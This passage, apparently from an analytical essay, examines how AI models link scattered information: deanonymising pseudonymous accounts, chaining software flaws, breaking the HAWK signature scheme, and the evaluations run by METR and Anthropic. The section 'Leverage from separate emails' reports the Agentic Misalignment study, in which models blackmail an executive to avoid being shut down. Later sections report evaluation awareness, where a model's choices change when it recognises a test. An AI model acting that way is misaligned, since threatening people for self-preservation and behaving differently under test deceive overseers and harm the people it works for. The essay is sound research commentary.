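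These rates probably overstate the danger to a careful person. People who link their accounts to their real names aren't trying to hide, and their posts may give away more. In the LinkedIn experiment, everyone also had an account to find. Suppose a system finds the right account for 54 of every 100 people who have one and picks a wrong account for 6. Suppose it also picks an account for 6 of every 100 people who don't have one. If only 100 of 1,000 people have accounts, it will produce 54 correct matches and 60 wrong ones. An employer or stalker who trusted those matches would harm strangers as well as the people they were looking for.

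The danger is that models can investigate people at low cost, which makes it practical to search for thousands whom nobody would have paid a detective to find. Lermen and colleagues don't credit the models with superhuman insight. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but would need hours for each person.

### Combining software flaws

Software developers often rate flaws one at a time and put off fixing those that look minor. This can be a mistake, because an attacker can combine minor flaws.

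Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a vulnerability that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The vulnerability combined two errors. One was an incomplete check in the network code, which was normally harmless. The other was in code that ordinary traffic could never reach. The first error made the second reachable, and together they let an attacker crash the machine remotely. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the vulnerability.

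Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, also report that the model chained four flaws into one attack on a web browser. On a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, it produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into partial footholds and combine these into complete attacks.

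Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles but was less effective at attacks that chain dozens of steps. According to the institute's summary, quoted by OODA Loop, the model could still carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when the institute directed it to and gave it access.

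Linking doesn't fully explain these results. Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for attacks, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The model also supplied expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a serious flaw and had a working attack by morning. Repeated attempts helped too. Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found the old fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. If each run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the connection, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. An attacker can therefore make up for unreliable linking by trying again, as long as a test shows when an attempt has worked.

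### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. The HAWK team confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

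Part of the discovery resembles Swanson's work on fish oil. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's structure would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could. The model reviewed the literature extensively and then found a usable symmetry. Besides recalling the earlier theorem, this took substantial mathematical reasoning and many computer experiments.

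Having several agents also helped. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second kept working on it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

The same Anthropic post describes a second result that shows persistence more clearly, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model's knowledge of the literature initially held it back, and it declined to look for a better attack on the grounds that so many people had already studied the cipher. A researcher had to urge it several times to aim for something new. It then wrote a billion tokens before the attack reached its final form.

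### Finding flaws in order to repair them

Nobody was using HAWK, and public review is meant to find such weaknesses before anyone uses a scheme. The same ability lets software developers find dangerous combinations in their own code. Carlini and colleagues mention that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of flaws, all of which proved real.

Defenders can stop an attack that depends on combining four flaws by repairing any one of them, at least until the attacker finds a substitute. An agent that can link flaws could therefore tell developers which minor repair to make first.

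Repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them, however. In April 2026, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Checking a result can also be slow. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Attackers avoid this delay when they can test an attack simply by running it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but warn of a difficult transition. Anthropic responded by giving Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important systems before similar models became widely available.

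The long-run case is weaker for privacy because a person can't withdraw ten years of posts that others have copied, the way a developer can repair a program. An agent could warn someone that a new post would complete a combination of details that identifies them, and an agency could use an agent to check a set of documents before releasing it, but both uses protect only information that is still unpublished.

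### Leverage from separate emails

An agent may also make a damaging connection that nobody asked it to look for. Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, with the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that the company was changing its priorities, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. No one told the model to combine these facts, but it could do so by threatening to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

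Many of the 16 models tested made the threat. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models came from different developers, so the behaviour wasn't specific to one company's training.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. The emails put the important facts close together and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A real inbox would contain thousands of irrelevant messages, and a real agent could usually raise an objection with someone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it stated that it was in a test. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting, although a model's statements about its situation don't reliably show what it has recognised.

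The experiment shows that some models would use a connection of this kind once they had it. It provides little evidence of how well models link information, because the link was easy. A model better at linking would find such leverage in larger and messier records, but whether it used the leverage would depend on other parts of its training.

Anthropic has reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, resorts to blackmail in this test. The improvement may be real, but the scenario is now famous, and newer models are more likely to recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts,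 up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's objection is that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic has become less confident about how its models behave in general. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

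### How evaluators use long tasks to judge danger

Breaking into a well-defended network or running an AI research programme takes many dependent steps. A model that fails most tasks longer than an hour is unlikely to do either on its own, so a short time horizon is reassuring. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR aggressively extrapolated the time horizon six months ahead and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held.

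The same argument would be less reassuring now. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 127 hours, or more than three working weeks.

METR's time-horizon estimates have also become imprecise. For Mythos Preview, the confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they weren't hard enough to show the model's limits. METR therefore gave weight to the model's mistakes. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it prioritised information poorly in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

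METR published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, based on observations from September. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. METR (2026) found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence came from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and from a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR took no payment, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

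Another assessment looked at effects inside Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

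Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

The result matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision not to apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has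 told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's central estimate is just under two, and its interval extends well above and below that, so the benchmark data alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for acceleration, but agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

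None of these assessments measures linking separately. The clearest sign that weak linking still limits dangerous uses comes from a biological risk exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and analysis, but it cited research with "only shallow contextual relevance" and misjudged which technical details mattered. It could find many possible connections but was much worse at judging which were worth pursuing.

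### What linking adds to general capability

Most of the evidence in this area doesn't isolate linking from a strong model's other skills. Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 at programming and planning as well as at combining flaws, so the rise from two working attacks to 181 could have several causes. The HAWK attack is a single case. In the blackmail experiment, the connection was easy to make, and the results are interesting almost entirely for what models did afterwards.

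The LinkedIn experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of linking, because the people and the candidate accounts stayed the same while the method changed. But the detailed comparison introduced more capable models along with a new way of using the evidence. A cleaner test would give one model the same facts twice, first on a single page and then scattered through thousands of pages. If the model produced the harmful result only from the single page, better linking would turn the scattered collection from harmless to dangerous.

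It still makes sense to treat linking as a separate risk because some safeguards depend on information staying scattered. Officials review documents individually before releasing them, developers postpone repairs to flaws that look minor on their own, and people post under pseudonyms because no single post identifies them. A model that easily joins scattered details would expose the people behind these pseudonyms, which better coding or more knowledge of chemistry alone would not do.

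Companies can keep some of this protection by limiting what any one agent can read. The limit may block a useful old note, since nobody can say in advance which notes an agent will need. But the loss can be small when the subjects are unrelated. To find the Norwegian closing rule, the billing agent needs the invoices, the customer table and the old notes file, but not the manager's calendar or parking receipts.
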